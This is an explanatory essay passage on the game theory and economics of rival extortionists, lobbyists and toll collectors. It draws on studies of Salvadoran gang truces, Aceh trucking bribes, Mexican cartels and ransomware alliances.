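If S valued each unit of movement at 10 and the others still lost 1 each, the policy would move towards S. The threats would then determine whether S had to compensate the state and W for the move. These conclusions hold only if payments are reliable and lose no value in transfer. Governments can't always sell their foreign policy for cash, and a payment that voters regard as tribute may hurt the payer much more than it helps the payer's opponent.

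### Lobbying with payments alone

Economists worked out the corresponding theory of rewards much earlier. *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) studies several bidders who try to influence one decision-maker. Each bidder names a payment for every action the decision-maker could take. The decision-maker picks the action that leaves him best off, and the bidders pay what they offered for that action. The model covers construction contracts and bribes to officials.

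Bidders can fail to coordinate too. In one of Bernheim and Whinston's examples, a seller has an object that can be divided into two parts:

| | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| First part | 6 | 5 |
| Second part | 5 | 6 |
| Whole object | 8 | 7 |

The best division gives A the first part and B the second, for a total value of 12. But in one equilibrium, each offers 7 for the whole object and nothing for either part. A gets the object and gains 1, B gains nothing, and the seller receives 7. Neither bidder can do better by bidding only for the part it would get in the best division, because the other has made no offer for the remaining part.

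To exclude such outcomes, Bernheim and Whinston consider "truthful" offers. A bidder's offers are truthful if the difference between his offers for any two actions equals the difference in what those actions are worth to him, except that he never offers less than zero. Whatever the others do, some truthful set of offers is among a bidder's best responses, so he loses nothing by making only truthful offers. When every bidder does so, the decision-maker takes the action with the highest total value. In the example, A then gains 5, B gains 4 and the seller gets only 3.

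Bernheim and Whinston also show that these are the only outcomes that survive when bidders can talk to each other but can't make binding agreements. In any other equilibrium, some group of bidders could arrange a change that would benefit all its members and that no smaller group within it would want to undo. S and W could similarly escape their worst coordination failure. If each stopped punishing concessions that it wanted, the state could no longer settle at (1, 0). The seller and the state both do better when those pressing them fail to coordinate.

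The decision-maker's payoff rises with the conflict between the bidders. Suppose the councillor from Dutta and colleagues' model could show both groups how he voted, and his vote is worth 10 to the first group and 6 to the second. In the truthful equilibrium, the first group pays him 6 to match the most its rival would offer, and he gains 5 after subtracting the 1 he loses by voting. If the vote were worth 9 to the second group, he would receive 9 and gain 8. When two bidders are dividing something of fixed value, he gets all of it.

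According to *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), which compares two literatures on incentives, research on the theory of active systems also examined agents with several principals and reached a similar result, apparently without drawing on Bernheim and Whinston's work. When two principals are equally strong, the agent captures all the profit.

Conflict between rivals can therefore help a target whether they use threats or payments. With threats alone, it can at best reduce the target's loss to nearly zero, but with payments the target ends up better off than if nobody had tried to influence it. A bidder's influence depends on how much it is willing to pay, while a threatener's depends on how much harm it can do.

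Rewards are also harder to spread across several targets, because a power can threaten many countries with the same punishment but can't give the same aid to two. *Competitive Alliance Formation* (Delgado-Vega and Pantoja 2026) models two great powers that each divide a fixed amount of support between two smaller countries in return for concessions. The incumbent power announces its terms first. If the newcomer then commits too much support to luring one country away, it leaves the other to the incumbent. A model with a single target, such as Madsen and Prat's, leaves out this problem.

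### Can rivals rely on targets to report on each other?

Madsen and Prat's schedules depend only on the policy the target picks. A threatener might do better if it could also respond to its rival's demands, but rivals often keep their terms secret. The target knows both sets of terms, so each threatener could ask the target for its rival's. Some shops with price-matching clauses similarly rely on customers to report a competitor's lower price.

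In *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents*, Han and Leal (2024) study this idea with payments. Each principal offers two payment schedules, one for normal use and one to punish a rival principal who abandons the expected terms. The agents tell each principal whether the other has deviated, and the majority report decides which schedule applies. If the agents split evenly, the principal pays them nothing.

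If the agents tell the truth, these offers can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. Sellers could charge a monopoly price, for example, because buyers would report any seller who undercut it and the others would immediately cut their prices too. But agents may be better off under the schedule meant to punish a deviator, which would give them a reason to report a deviation that never happened, and the theory doesn't predict when they would do so.

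Han and Leal tested this at McMaster University in Canada with 140 people in groups of four. Two members of each group acted as principals and two as agents, and the groups stayed together for 16 paid rounds. In one game, the principals earned 40 points each if both agents chose the cooperative actions and 10 each if neither did. If only one agent did, one principal earned 60 and the other nothing. In the second game, the principal who would have earned 60 earned 90 instead.

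In each round, each principal offered a normal schedule and a punishing one, saw the other's offers, and then either kept both schedules or secretly replaced them with a single new one. The agents saw the final offers and told each principal whether the other had deviated. If both agents reported no deviation, the normal schedule applied. If both reported a deviation, the punishing schedule applied. If they disagreed, that principal paid them nothing. In further sessions with 74 people, computers played the agents and always told the truth.

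Principals kept their two schedules about two-thirds of the time, which left 724 pairs of reports that could affect payments in the 34 groups with usable records. Both agents told the truth in 67.3% of these pairs, both lied in 6.6%, and only one lied in 26.1%. About one report in five was false. Honesty varied widely among agents, with 29% never lying and 34% lying at least a quarter of the time.

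The agents disagreed less in later rounds because they got better at telling the truth together and at lying together. Han and Leal estimate that the average chance of a joint lie rose from about 9% at the start to just under 20% by the end. In many groups it reached nearly 40%, while in some truthful groups it stayed below 5%. These estimates account for differences between groups and for whether both agents stood to gain by lying. Even the starting estimate is above the 6.6% observed over all rounds, so the estimated rise is probably more reliable than the levels.

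Agents found it hard to profit from lying together. Those in groups that managed it at least once earned about 8% less than those in groups that never did, presumably because failed attempts brought them nothing. The prospect of losing everything after a disagreement seems to have discouraged lies, as intended. But joint lies were still becoming more common, so sixteen rounds may have been too few to show how often agents would lie after more practice.

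The experiment bears on threats only indirectly. An agent could be denied payment but not injured, and no principal could take revenge on an agent who had reported him. A shopkeeper who tells one gang what another has demanded takes a much greater risk, and might lie or keep quiet even if he had nothing to gain from either gang. The check on lying also requires comparing two agents' reports, which the gangs cannot do when they both press the same lone shopkeeper.

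## When do rivals gain by merging, colluding or buying each other out?

Rivals pressing the same target could merge, agree on what each will demand, or pay one another to leave. Whether they do better this way than by acting separately depends mostly on how their demands affect each other.

Suppose two barons have each stretched a chain across the same river, and each charges a toll to let a boat pass. A merchant has to pay both, so the demands are additive. Merchants differ in how much a trip is worth to them, and the share who travel is 1 minus the total toll.

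If the second baron charges t₂, the first earns t₁(1 − t₁ − t₂), which is highest when t₁ = (1 − t₂)/2. The second reasons in the same way, so both charge 1/3. The total toll is 2/3, a third of the merchants travel, and the barons earn 1/9 each, or 2/9 together. If they merged, they would charge a single toll of 1/2, half the merchants would travel, and they would earn 1/4. The merger would lower the toll each merchant pays by a quarter and raise the barons' combined income by an eighth.

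Both sides gain because a baron who raises his toll drives away merchants who would also have paid the other baron. Acting alone, he ignores that loss, but the owner of both chains would bear it himself. The problem grows with the number of collectors:

| Collectors | Total toll | Merchants who travel | Collectors' income together | Merchants' gain from trade after tolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.125 |
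| 2 | 0.67 | 33% | 0.222 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 17% | 0.139 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 9% | 0.083 | 0.004 |

In *Corruption*, Shleifer and Vishny (1993) applied this reasoning to officials who sell permits. A business that needs permits from several agencies, each setting its own bribe, pays more than it would to a single boss who controlled them all, yet the agencies together collect less than that boss would. The outcome is worst when new officials can keep inventing permits.

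The merger helps the barons only because merchants can stay at home. Merging usually doesn't help two gangs with separate punishments take more from a shopkeeper who can't leave.

The barons could also agree to charge 1/4 each without merging. But either could then raise his own toll to 3/8 and earn 0.141 instead of 0.125, which would cut the other's income to 0.094. This cheating would also hurt the merchants, because the barons would cheat by charging more than the agreed price, whereas members of an ordinary cartel cheat by charging less.

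Rivals with conflicting demands may gain even more from a deal. The two groups that wanted a councillor to vote in opposite ways had to keep outdoing each other's threats, so the stronger group expected to gain only 4 and the weaker group nothing. If the stronger group paid the weaker one to stay away, it could win with the minimum threat of 2 and gain 9.5 before the payment. Any payment below 5.5 would leave both groups better off, and the councillor's expected loss would fall from 5.7 to 1.5. However, the weaker group might accept the payment and still threaten the councillor.

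### Rivals who want the same victim

A victim may instead need to pay only one of the rivals. Suppose two gangs offer to protect a shop whose owner would lose 5 without protection, and protecting the shop costs either gang 1. If the owner can choose freely, the gangs undercut each other until the fee is barely above 1. A merged gang could charge up to 5. It might also spend less on protection, since it would no longer have to defend the shop against the other gang.

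This kind of competition requires that the victim can choose between gangs and that the gang he chooses can keep the other away. Konrad and Skaperdas (2012), in *The market for protection and the origin of the state*, argue that rulers and mafias usually fight over territory instead, and the people who live there pay whoever wins. A ruler can't credibly promise lower tribute, because he takes whatever his subjects can't keep from him.

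In their model, people choose between farming and banditry, and each peasant divides his time between working and guarding his harvest. In a simple version without rulers, peasants spend half their time on guard and lose half of what they produce, so each keeps a quarter of what he could produce in a safe world. Half the population become bandits, because a bandit gets as much as a peasant keeps.

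A ruler can protect the harvest more cheaply by hiring guards, but he collects what the bandits used to take. If peasants can resist him as well as they could resist bandits, they still keep a quarter. If there are several rulers, each must also hire warriors to defend his territory against the others.

The figures below come from applying the model to 1,000 people, not counting the rulers. The assumptions are that each ruler needs a staff of 20, that his share of the peasants equals his share of the warriors, and that protection rises with the square root of the number of guards per peasant.

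| Rulers | Warriors | Total output | Rulers' income together | Income per ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 250 | – | – |
| 1 | 0 | 392 | 142 | 142 |
| 2 | 222 | 295 | 45 | 23 |
| 3 | 269 | 269 | 19 | 6 |
| 4 | 286 | 254 | 4 | 1 |

With a fifth ruler, all five would make losses. With four, output is hardly higher than with no ruler, because the people who no longer work as bandits work as warriors instead. Konrad and Skaperdas call this the tragedy of coercion.

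If the four rulers merged, their joint income would rise from 4 to 142. The peasants would neither lose nor gain, since each keeps a quarter in every row. But they could lose if the merged ruler were harder to resist. In one of Konrad and Skaperdas's examples, peasants are less able to defend their harvest against a ruler than against bandits. They spend two-thirds of their time on guard, and what they keep falls from 0.25 to about 0.15.

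The peasants would do best by organising their own defence. But each would rather leave the guarding to his neighbours, so self-governing groups have to stay small. A small group surrounded by predators has to spend too much per person on defence, and Konrad and Skaperdas found no long-run equilibrium in which such a group survives alongside competing rulers.

### Is one gang better than several?

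If a single ruler wastes less than four rulers would, perhaps the public should prefer a single gang. In *Defense of Organized Crime*, the economist James Buchanan (1972) made a related argument, mainly about the sale of illegal goods, that law enforcement benefits from some degree of monopoly in crime. A monopolist raises his price by selling less, which is bad for the public if he sells bread but may be good for it if he sells heroin.

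The argument applies poorly to extortion, because an extortionist has no product to sell less of. A monopolist may use less violence because he has no rivals to fight, but he still has an incentive to collect as much as each victim will pay. When the barons merge, more merchants pay because more boats travel.

Sisk (1982), in *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly*, re-examined the case for criminal monopoly by including police who charge criminals for not enforcing the law. The toll arithmetic suggests why this matters. Suppose the share of customers who buy is 1 minus the price, and the police charge a fee on every sale. If many gangs compete, they add nothing to the fee, the police set it at 1/2, and half the customers buy. A single gang adds its own markup, so only a third of the customers buy, as with the two barons. But if the gang and the police agree to split the profits, the price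 returns to 1/2, and sales are as high as when the gangs competed. So where the police are corrupt, a monopoly may reduce crime only as long as it and the police don't make such an agreement.

### Why buyouts stall

When a merger raises the rivals' joint income, one of them might try to buy the others. *Mergers for Monopoly* (Mackay, 1984) opens with the quotation "Unless there are legal restraints, anyone can monopolize an industry". The buyer would pay the former owners with a share of the monopoly's profits. The paper's subtitle describes the difficulties as problems of expectations and commitments, and a small example with ordinary firms shows how they arise.

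Suppose three firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 1 minus total output. A firm that produces q when total output is Q earns q(1 − Q). This is the barons' formula, with output in place of the toll and the price in place of the traffic. Each firm produces 1/4, the price is 1/4, and each earns 1/16.

If two of them merge, two firms remain, and each produces 1/3 and earns 1/9. The merged pair's income falls from 2/16 (0.125) to 1/9 (0.111). The pair cuts its combined output from 1/2 to 1/3, which raises the price, but the third firm responds by producing more. The third firm's income rises from 0.0625 to 0.111.

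*Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983), by Stephen Salant, Sheldon Switzer and Robert Reynolds, shows that with a straight-line demand curve and equal, constant costs, a merger is profitable only if it includes at least 80% of the firms. The result depends on those assumptions, and David Hennessy's *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions under which Any Horizontal Merger Is Profitable* (2000) gives others under which every such merger is profitable.

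With three firms, an owner who buys out both rivals loses money, even though a merger of all three would raise their joint income from 0.1875 to 0.25. If one rival sells and the other refuses, the one who refused has a single competitor left and earns 1/9, so each will hold out for at least 1/9. The buyer pays 2/9 and keeps 0.028 of the monopoly profit of 0.25, which is less than the 0.0625 he earned before. With four firms, he would have to pay 3/9, which is more than the whole monopoly profit. With two, he pays 1/9 and keeps 0.139, so the purchase is worthwhile.

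Kamien and Zang (1990), in *The Limits of Monopolization Through Acquisition*, studied games in which owners try to buy one another's firms before competing. They concluded that acquisitions can create a monopoly only in industries with relatively few firms. Partial monopolies are also limited, and a rule against owning more than half the firms can prevent them entirely.

The buyer could avoid the problem by offering to buy only if both owners sell. If either refuses, all three still earn 1/16 each, so each owner should accept slightly more than 1/16. The buyer then keeps almost 1/8, nearly twice what he began with. The owners have reason to believe he would buy neither firm after a refusal, because merging with only one would lose him money. So hold-outs can stop a buyout mainly when the buyer can't make such all-or-nothing offers, or when the owners don't believe them.

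### When threateners buy each other out

The difficulty applies directly to the barons, since their incomes follow the same formula. If two of three barons merged, they would lower their combined toll from 1/2 to 1/3, and the third would raise his from 1/4 to 1/3. The difficulty applies to other kinds of threateners only if a hold-out benefits when the others merge, he is safe from them, and the buyout eliminates little waste.

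A gang can pressure a rival to sell by threatening to burn down his headquarters, whereas an owner in ordinary business can usually refuse to sell and keep his factory. If the buyer in the three-firm example could credibly threaten to reduce a hold-out's income from 0.111 to 0.05, both rivals would sell for 0.05 each, and the buyer would keep 0.15. This assumes that a hold-out can't make the same threat against the buyer.

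The four rulers in the earlier table also have much more to gain than the three firms, because they waste almost everything on fighting. If one ruler wanted to buy out the other three, each could expect to earn 23 by holding out as the buyer's only remaining rival. The buyer would therefore pay about 68 in total and keep 74, compared with the 1 he earned before. With three rulers, even a merger of two would raise their joint income from 12 to 23. Rivalries that waste more income should therefore be easier to end by purchase, at least if the merged ruler can hold his new territory as easily as the others hold theirs.

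A buyer also has to be sure that the seller will stay out. A brewer who sells his brewery hands over the vats, but a gang leader who is bought out keeps the friends and reputation he would need to return. The buyer may have to pay him a pension for as long as he could come back.

### Buyouts attract newcomers

Konrad and Skaperdas note that large profits tend to attract competitors. A ruler who has just paid 68 for a monopoly also has the most for competitors to take.

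Suppose a baron who owns the only chain on the river earns 0.25 a year. A newcomer puts up a second chain, and with both in place each owner would earn 0.111. The baron pays the newcomer 0.111 a year to take his chain down and keeps 0.139. Then a second newcomer appears. If the baron lets him stay, the baron will earn 0.111 and owe all of it to the first newcomer, so he pays the second one too and keeps 0.028. When a third arrives, the baron will lose 0.083 a year if he pays and 0.111 if he refuses, so he pays again.

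Each purchase was the baron's best response to the newcomer he faced at the time, but together the purchases have left him with a loss on a river that used to be profitable. If he had never bought anyone out and all three newcomers had stayed, he would still earn 0.04. He has become a target himself, with the same problem as a victim whose payments attract new extortionists.

Buyouts might also attract more newcomers. Without buyouts, the first newcomer earns 0.111, the second 0.0625 and the third 0.04, so if running a chain costs 0.05 a year, the third stays away. With buyouts, every newcomer can expect 0.111. A monopoly created by buying out rivals is therefore likely to last only if something else keeps newcomers out, such as a narrow river or a reputation for violence.

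### Getting paid not to sell

A threatener who is willing to sell out can sometimes make more money by not selling. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, study a seller with one indivisible object, such as a weapon or a patent, that would let its buyer harm the other potential buyers. The same reasoning applies to a small gang that would make any larger gang that absorbed it much more dangerous.

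Suppose three countries might buy a weapon:

| Who gets the weapon | Effect on A | Effect on B | Effect on C | Most the seller can collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| A | +4 | −5 | −6 | 8 |
| B | −4 | +3 | −2 | 12 |
| C | −1 | −1 | +1 | 14 |

The seller asks all three countries to take part in a sale and announces that if one refuses, the weapon will go to the country that the refuser fears most. A fears B most, while B and C both fear A most. A would lose 4 by refusing, B would lose 5 and C would lose 6, so each will pay up to that amount to ensure that none of them gets the weapon. The seller collects 15 and keeps the weapon.

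Selling to A would bring in less. A would pay 8, which is the 4 it gains from the weapon plus the 4 it would lose if B got it. B and C would pay nothing, since A getting the weapon is the outcome they fear most. If the weapon goes to C, A and B buy nothing but still pay 3 and 4 respectively to avoid a worse outcome.

In general, let f_i be country i's worst fear, v_i the weapon's value to it, and h_i the total harm to the others if it gets the weapon. The most the seller can collect is

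Σf_i + max(0, the largest v_i − h_i).

So the seller should keep the weapon whenever every possible buyer would harm the others more than it would gain. That is also the best outcome for the four parties as a group. But each of the three countries pays the seller as much as it would lose if its most feared rival got the weapon, so it ends up as badly off as if that rival had been armed.

The countries would all be better off if they refused together, since the seller would then keep the weapon and collect nothing. But if all the others refuse, any country can accept and get the weapon for slightly less than its value. Jehiel and colleagues show that agreements to refuse break down for this reason when the buyers can't pay each other. When buyers can pay each other, they can usually find an agreement that leaves them all better off. But a seller who anticipates a particular agreement can design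 a sale that tempts some of its members to break it.

The seller doesn't need to know exactly how much each country values the weapon or how much harm that country would do with it. In an example with two buyers, the weapon's value to each buyer and the harm that buyer would do to the other by owning it are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each buyer's two numbers are known only to that buyer. The best sale for the seller charges a buyer 3/8 even if it values the weapon too little to have a chance of getting it. The seller sells only if at least one buyer values the weapon at 3/4 or more, and earns about 1.11 on average. If the weapon did no harm to the other buyer, the best auction would earn about 0.42. Because the seller responds to what buyers will pay and can't observe the harm, the weapon sometimes goes to a buyer who does more harm than it gains.

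Jehiel and colleagues had Ukraine in mind. When the Soviet Union broke up, 176 intercontinental missiles were on Ukrainian soil, and by one estimate a working arsenal would have cost over $5 billion a year to maintain. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared they would spread. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million for dismantling and $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was also thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

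Ukraine's case fits the model only loosely. Some of the money went toward dismantling the weapons, and Ukraine had good reasons to give up weapons it could hardly afford to maintain. Jehiel and colleagues say only that their model adds an economic element to Ukraine's strategy.

The seller must convince others that it would arm the enemy of anyone who refuses to pay, and that it won't sell the weapon once everyone has paid. A seller who still has the weapon could ask for more money next year. Ukraine could make its promise not to sell credible by destroying the missiles, but a gang leader who has been paid to stay independent can't easily disband his gang.

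The scheme also works only if there is a single object to sell. A dealer with plenty of rifles can arm both sides, and in the model in *War profiteering* (Vesperoni, 2014), this is always the most profitable choice if the two sides' shares of what they are fighting over add up to the whole. Neither side then has a reason to pay the dealer not to sell the rifles, unless the dealer can commit to not selling them to the other side either.

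## What happened to victims when real extortionists competed or made peace?

In March 2016, the two main gangs in El Salvador, MS-13 and Barrio 18, agreed to stop invading each other's territory. Homicides fell by nearly half in the next three months, but the gangs demanded more money from their victims, even though they no longer had a war to pay for. Brown, Montero and colleagues found this increase in *Market Structure and Extortion*, using the records of a wholesale distributor whose drivers had paid the gangs more than 50,000 times.

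The distributor delivers consumer goods and medicines to shops and pharmacies across the country. Before making a delivery in gang territory, a driver meets a representative of the gang and phones the company's security team, which confirms the payment amount and records it. The phone call makes it harder for drivers to invent payments. The records cover 51,576 payments between March 2012 and March 2019. The average payment was about $8, and the daily total for a truck with any payments was about $16, roughly half what the company spent on the driver's labour.

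The distributor can't choose which gang to pay, because each gang usually controls its territory alone and charges for the right to deliver there. A truck that only passes through can usually avoid paying. The gangs were therefore fighting over the right to collect, like the two car-minders who each claim the same street, rather than competing to be the gang the distributor chose to pay.

### The 2016 pact

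The government was also changing its policing at the time, so a change in payments after the pact could not be attributed to the pact alone. Brown and colleagues therefore compared municipalities where both gangs had been killing people with municipalities where one gang had committed nearly all the gang killings. The pact should have made little difference in the second group, where the dominant gang had no serious rival.

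The study measured how contested each municipality was by taking each gang's share of the two gangs' killings over the previous three years, squaring the two shares and adding them. The result is 0.5 if the gangs killed equally often and 1 if one gang did all the killing. The quarter of municipalities with the highest scores served as the comparison group. After the pact, gang homicides fell in the contested municipalities and hardly changed in the comparison group.

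Extortion payments rose by about 22% more in the contested municipalities than in the comparison group. Estimates that allow for differences between delivery routes range from 23% to 30%. The margin of error on the 22% estimate runs from about 4% to just over 40%, so the evidence that payments rose is much stronger than the evidence on how much they rose. The rise became clear about four months after the pact. It came from the gangs taking more at each collection, not from collecting more often.

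Each gang already had a monopoly on its own streets, so it isn't obvious why a truce should have this effect. In Brown and colleagues' model, a gang chooses how hard to fight for territory and how much to charge the distributor for each unit of goods. The distributor then raises its price, and customers buy less. The model assumes that fighting makes extortion harder to collect, because a gang has a limited number of members and a war makes all their work more dangerous. The figures below apply the model with values from the range Brown and colleagues simulate.

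| | Gangs fight | Gangs keep a pact |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion per unit | 6.7 cents | 10 cents |
| Price to customers | 13.3 cents | 15 cents |
| Units sold | 1,000 | 750 |
| Each gang's profit, before fixed costs | $17 | $38 |

The model's prediction depends on the assumption that fighting makes collecting harder. Without it, the gangs would charge 10 cents whether or not they were at war. Brown and colleagues looked for evidence that the assumption holds and found that arrests of gang members for making threats rose after the pact in places where the gangs had competed. Arrests for threats unconnected with gangs did not rise, which suggests that the increase did not happen because police had fewer murders to investigate and more time for such cases. There is weaker evidence that gangs spent longer on each payment and raised their demands most at shops that received valuable deliveries.

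Several checks support the main result. Before the pact, payments followed similar trends in the two groups of municipalities. Measuring competition by the gang membership of prison inmates instead of by homicides gave a rise of 24% to 28%. Moving the line between contested and uncontested municipalities gave estimates of 18% to 30%, and using smaller districts gave 17% to 22%. Accounting for a government policing programme made almost no difference. Brown and colleagues also found no sign that households in the contested areas had become richer or that the distributor had changed its routes. Some other event in the contested municipalities in the spring of 2016 could still explain the result, but it would have had to raise extortion there without affecting these other measures.

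### Who paid in the end

The distributor passed the extra expense on. It kept delivering the same goods to the same shops, but its margin (the difference between what it paid for goods and what it charged for them) rose by about 12% on the deliveries closest to where its drivers paid the gangs. The distributor's margin rose by nearly a dollar for each additional dollar of extortion. Margins rose most on staple foods, which people have to buy, so poor households probably bore a large share of the increase.

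Brown and colleagues also found that drug prices at pharmacies rose by about 8% in the contested municipalities. Hospital visits for chronic illnesses such as diabetes rose by about 9%, while total visits barely changed, which fits the idea that some patients could no longer afford their medicines.

The rise in drug prices seems too large for the distributor's payments to explain. An average trip carried about $3,500 of goods, so $16 in extortion was less than half a per cent of their value, and a 22% increase would add only about a tenth of a per cent. The gangs may also have extorted more from the pharmacies or from other firms that supplied them. Brown and colleagues consider direct extortion of pharmacies, though the health ministry told them it was much less common than extortion of suppliers. The estimated price rise is also imprecise, with a margin of error that reaches below 1%.

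They calculate that the harm from higher extortion cancelled much, and perhaps all, of the benefit from fewer killings. That conclusion is less certain than the finding that the gangs charged more, because it also requires putting a monetary value on the lives saved.

### Checkpoints in Aceh

Truckers in the Indonesian province of Aceh, by contrast, had to pay many collectors on each trip. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, sent local surveyors to ride with them on 304 trips between November 2005 and July 2006. The surveyors attracted little attention because truck drivers usually have an assistant, and they recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to soldiers, police and weigh-station attendants. These payments averaged about $40 a trip, or 13% of its total cost, which was more than the driver and his assistant earned.

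In a dozen interviews after similar trips, drivers claimed to have paid more than twice what surveyors usually saw drivers pay. Drivers received a fixed sum for expenses and kept whatever was left, so they had good reason to exaggerate to their employers and to bargain hard at the checkpoints, even with a surveyor beside them.

A peace agreement had just ended a 30-year civil war in Aceh, and the government was withdrawing from the province more than half of its soldiers and police, who had staffed many of the checkpoints. On the western route, which runs from Aceh into neighbouring North Sumatra, the average number of checkpoints in Aceh fell from about 31 to 2.5 during the study. The number in North Sumatra, which the withdrawal did not affect, stayed at about 12. Olken and Barron could therefore see how collectors in North Sumatra responded when many of those in Aceh left.

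Truckers paid less in total after some officers left, but the officers who stayed took a good part of the gain by charging more. For every 1% fall in the number of checkpoints on the whole route, the average payment at a North Sumatran checkpoint rose by between 0.5% and 0.8%. If all the remaining checkpoints responded in the same way, the average payment would have risen by 76% to 127% as the number of checkpoints fell from about 42 to 15, and a driver's total payments at checkpoints would have fallen by 20% to 38%. The total would have fallen by 65% if the remaining officers had not raised their prices.

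This agrees with the toll model, in which fewer collectors each charge more but travellers pay less overall. With a straight-line demand curve, though, the model predicts the amounts poorly. It predicts that going from 42 collectors to 15 would reduce the total toll by only about 4%, because even 15 would take almost everything that made the trip worthwhile. The officers in Aceh took far less than that. Olken and Barron suggest that officers might hold back if high bribes could provoke a political reaction that closed all the checkpoints.

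The officers may not have set their prices independently. If a commander had fixed the total, officers at the remaining checkpoints would have raised their prices enough to make up for all the lost payments, and most of the estimates are consistent with that. However, a comparison of districts within Aceh gives some evidence that officers set prices separately. On the Indonesian road between Jakarta and Bandung, truckers mostly made monthly payments to police officials and allied criminal organisations and paid little at checkpoints. Olken and Barron think the collectors there may have centralised the business to avoid overcharging.

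Prices also depended on each officer's bargaining position. A visible gun raised the average payment by about 17%, and each additional officer raised it by about 5%. On the western route, drivers paid 16% more at the end of a trip than at the beginning. An officer at the last checkpoint can bargain over the full value of arriving, but earlier officers have to allow for what the later ones will take. If a cargo is worth 100 on arrival and each of two officers takes half of what he can bargain over, the second takes 50 and the first takes half of the remaining 50, or 25. Olken and Barron found no such pattern on the other route, which passes through several cities where a truck might end its journey early.

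### Cartels in Mexico

Magaloni, Robles and colleagues found in *Living in Fear* (2020) that people in Mexico were most likely to face extortion where drug cartels were fighting over territory. The cartel La Familia Michoacana, for example, gave loans and grants to people in its home region in its early years, and hundreds marched in its support when it lost its leader in December 2010. After the cartel split and rivals moved in, the competing groups charged residents and businesses for protection until local entrepreneurs took up arms against them in 2013.

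Part of the explanation is how long each cartel expects to stay. A cartel that is sure of its territory has reason to treat residents well because it needs them to keep quiet and tell it about strangers, while a cartel that may be gone next year takes what it can now. The economist Mancur Olson called the two stationary and roving bandits. Magaloni and colleagues add that restraint earns a cartel little goodwill if its rivals rob the same people anyway, and that a cartel at war needs money.

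Researchers surveyed 2,700 people in July 2011, using a method that let respondents conceal their own answers. Some heard three harmless statements, such as that they had given to charity, and said how many were true of them but not which ones. Others heard the same three statements plus a fourth, that they had given money to criminals for protection. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who had paid, which was about 12% over the previous six months.

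Magaloni and colleagues used data extracted from Google News to identify where cartels competed. They counted a municipality as contested if at least two cartels had operated there in every year from 2008 to 2010. They estimate that 22% of people in the most violent contested municipalities had paid criminals for protection. The figure was about 19 percentage points lower in less violent municipalities with a single cartel. An estimated 17% of people in those single-cartel municipalities had asked someone in organised crime for help.

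Complaints to prosecutors and a separate national survey of crime victims show the same pattern, but other results fit less well. All the most violent municipalities were contested, so the study can't fully separate the effect of having several cartels from the effect of violence. When the study used a second source of data on where cartels operated, having a single cartel made no significant difference. Capturing a cartel's leader should shorten how long the cartel expects to stay, but captures were associated only with less help for residents, not with more extortion. Magaloni and colleagues reply that captures increase violence between cartels, which then increases extortion.

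### Do the three studies conflict?

The findings from El Salvador and Aceh are compatible because the payments worked differently. In Aceh, each collector's demand added to a driver's total, so the driver saved money whenever a collector left. In El Salvador, a truck paid one gang for each delivery area, so peace between the gangs did not remove a payment. Brown and colleagues tested whether the gangs took less from trucks that had to pay at many other stops, as a chain of toll collectors would. They found almost no relationship between the size of a payment and the number of other payments on the same route.

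| | El Salvador | Aceh | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the demands were related | One gang per territory, with the boundaries in dispute | Additive | Rival cartels in the same municipality, possibly charging the same people |
| What changed or differed | The gangs stopped fighting | Many collectors left | Some municipalities had one cartel and others had several |
| How long collectors expected to stay | Probably longer after the pact | North Sumatran officers were not withdrawing | Probably less time where cartels fought |
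| Effect on victims | Larger payments | Larger payments per stop, but a lower total | More people paid where cartels fought |

The findings from Mexico and El Salvador seem to conflict, since extortion was more common where cartels fought but rose when gangs made peace. But Brown and colleagues also compared Salvadoran municipalities with one another and found the same pattern as in Mexico, with the distributor paying more where gangs competed. Gangs can extort more from a prosperous town and have more reason to fight over it, so fighting and extortion can occur together even if fighting reduces extortion. Magaloni and colleagues controlled for poverty, urbanisation and the location of border crossings, but they had no truce that would let them compare the same places at war and at peace.

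The two studies also measure different things. The Mexican survey shows how many people paid, but not how much or to how many cartels. If two cartels in one town each demand protection money, more residents will probably pay somebody, and some may pay twice. The Salvadoran records show the size of each payment, and the pact made payments larger but not more frequent. So wars between cartels could spread extortion to more people, while peace could let each collector demand more from those already paying.

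How long collectors expect to stay may matter less than what they can gain by demanding less. After the pact, the Salvadoran gangs could expect to keep their territory for longer, which should have made them gentler according to the Mexican argument. But extortion was their main source of income, and the distributor kept delivering when the price went up, so they had little to gain from charging less. A Mexican cartel with a secure territory could give up some protection money and earn it back from drugs if residents kept its secrets. None of the three studies tests this explanation directly. Olken and Barron did check whether officers raised their prices shortly before leaving, when they had no future payments to protect, and found no sign of it.

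None of these victims could choose between rival protectors, so the studies do not test whether competing gangs would undercut each other. The studies also contain little evidence about people who refused to pay. The distributor kept paying and mostly avoided violence, and a shop that had closed because of extortion would have received no deliveries to record.

### Alliances between ransomware groups

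A ransomware group encrypts its victim's files and demands money for the key. Many groups also steal copies and threaten to publish them. The large groups supply the software and run websites that list their victims, while independent hackers called affiliates break into the victims' computers and keep most of the ransom.

In September 2025, a group called DragonForce announced a coalition with two others, LockBit and Qilin. DragonForce had decided to call itself a cartel that March, according to Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight*. ThaiCERT's *LockBit Ransomware Gang Forms Alliance with Qilin and DragonForce* (2025) reports that the three groups said they would share information, techniques and resources, and invited others to join. The security company ReliaQuest predicted that the alliance could restore LockBit's reputation among affiliates, which a police operation had damaged in 2024,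 and lead to a surge of attacks on critical infrastructure (The Hacker News, 2025). LockBit's earlier partnership with a group called Maze, in 2020, had popularised the practice of both encrypting and stealing a victim's files, according to Paganini's *DragonForce, LockBit, and Qilin* (2025).

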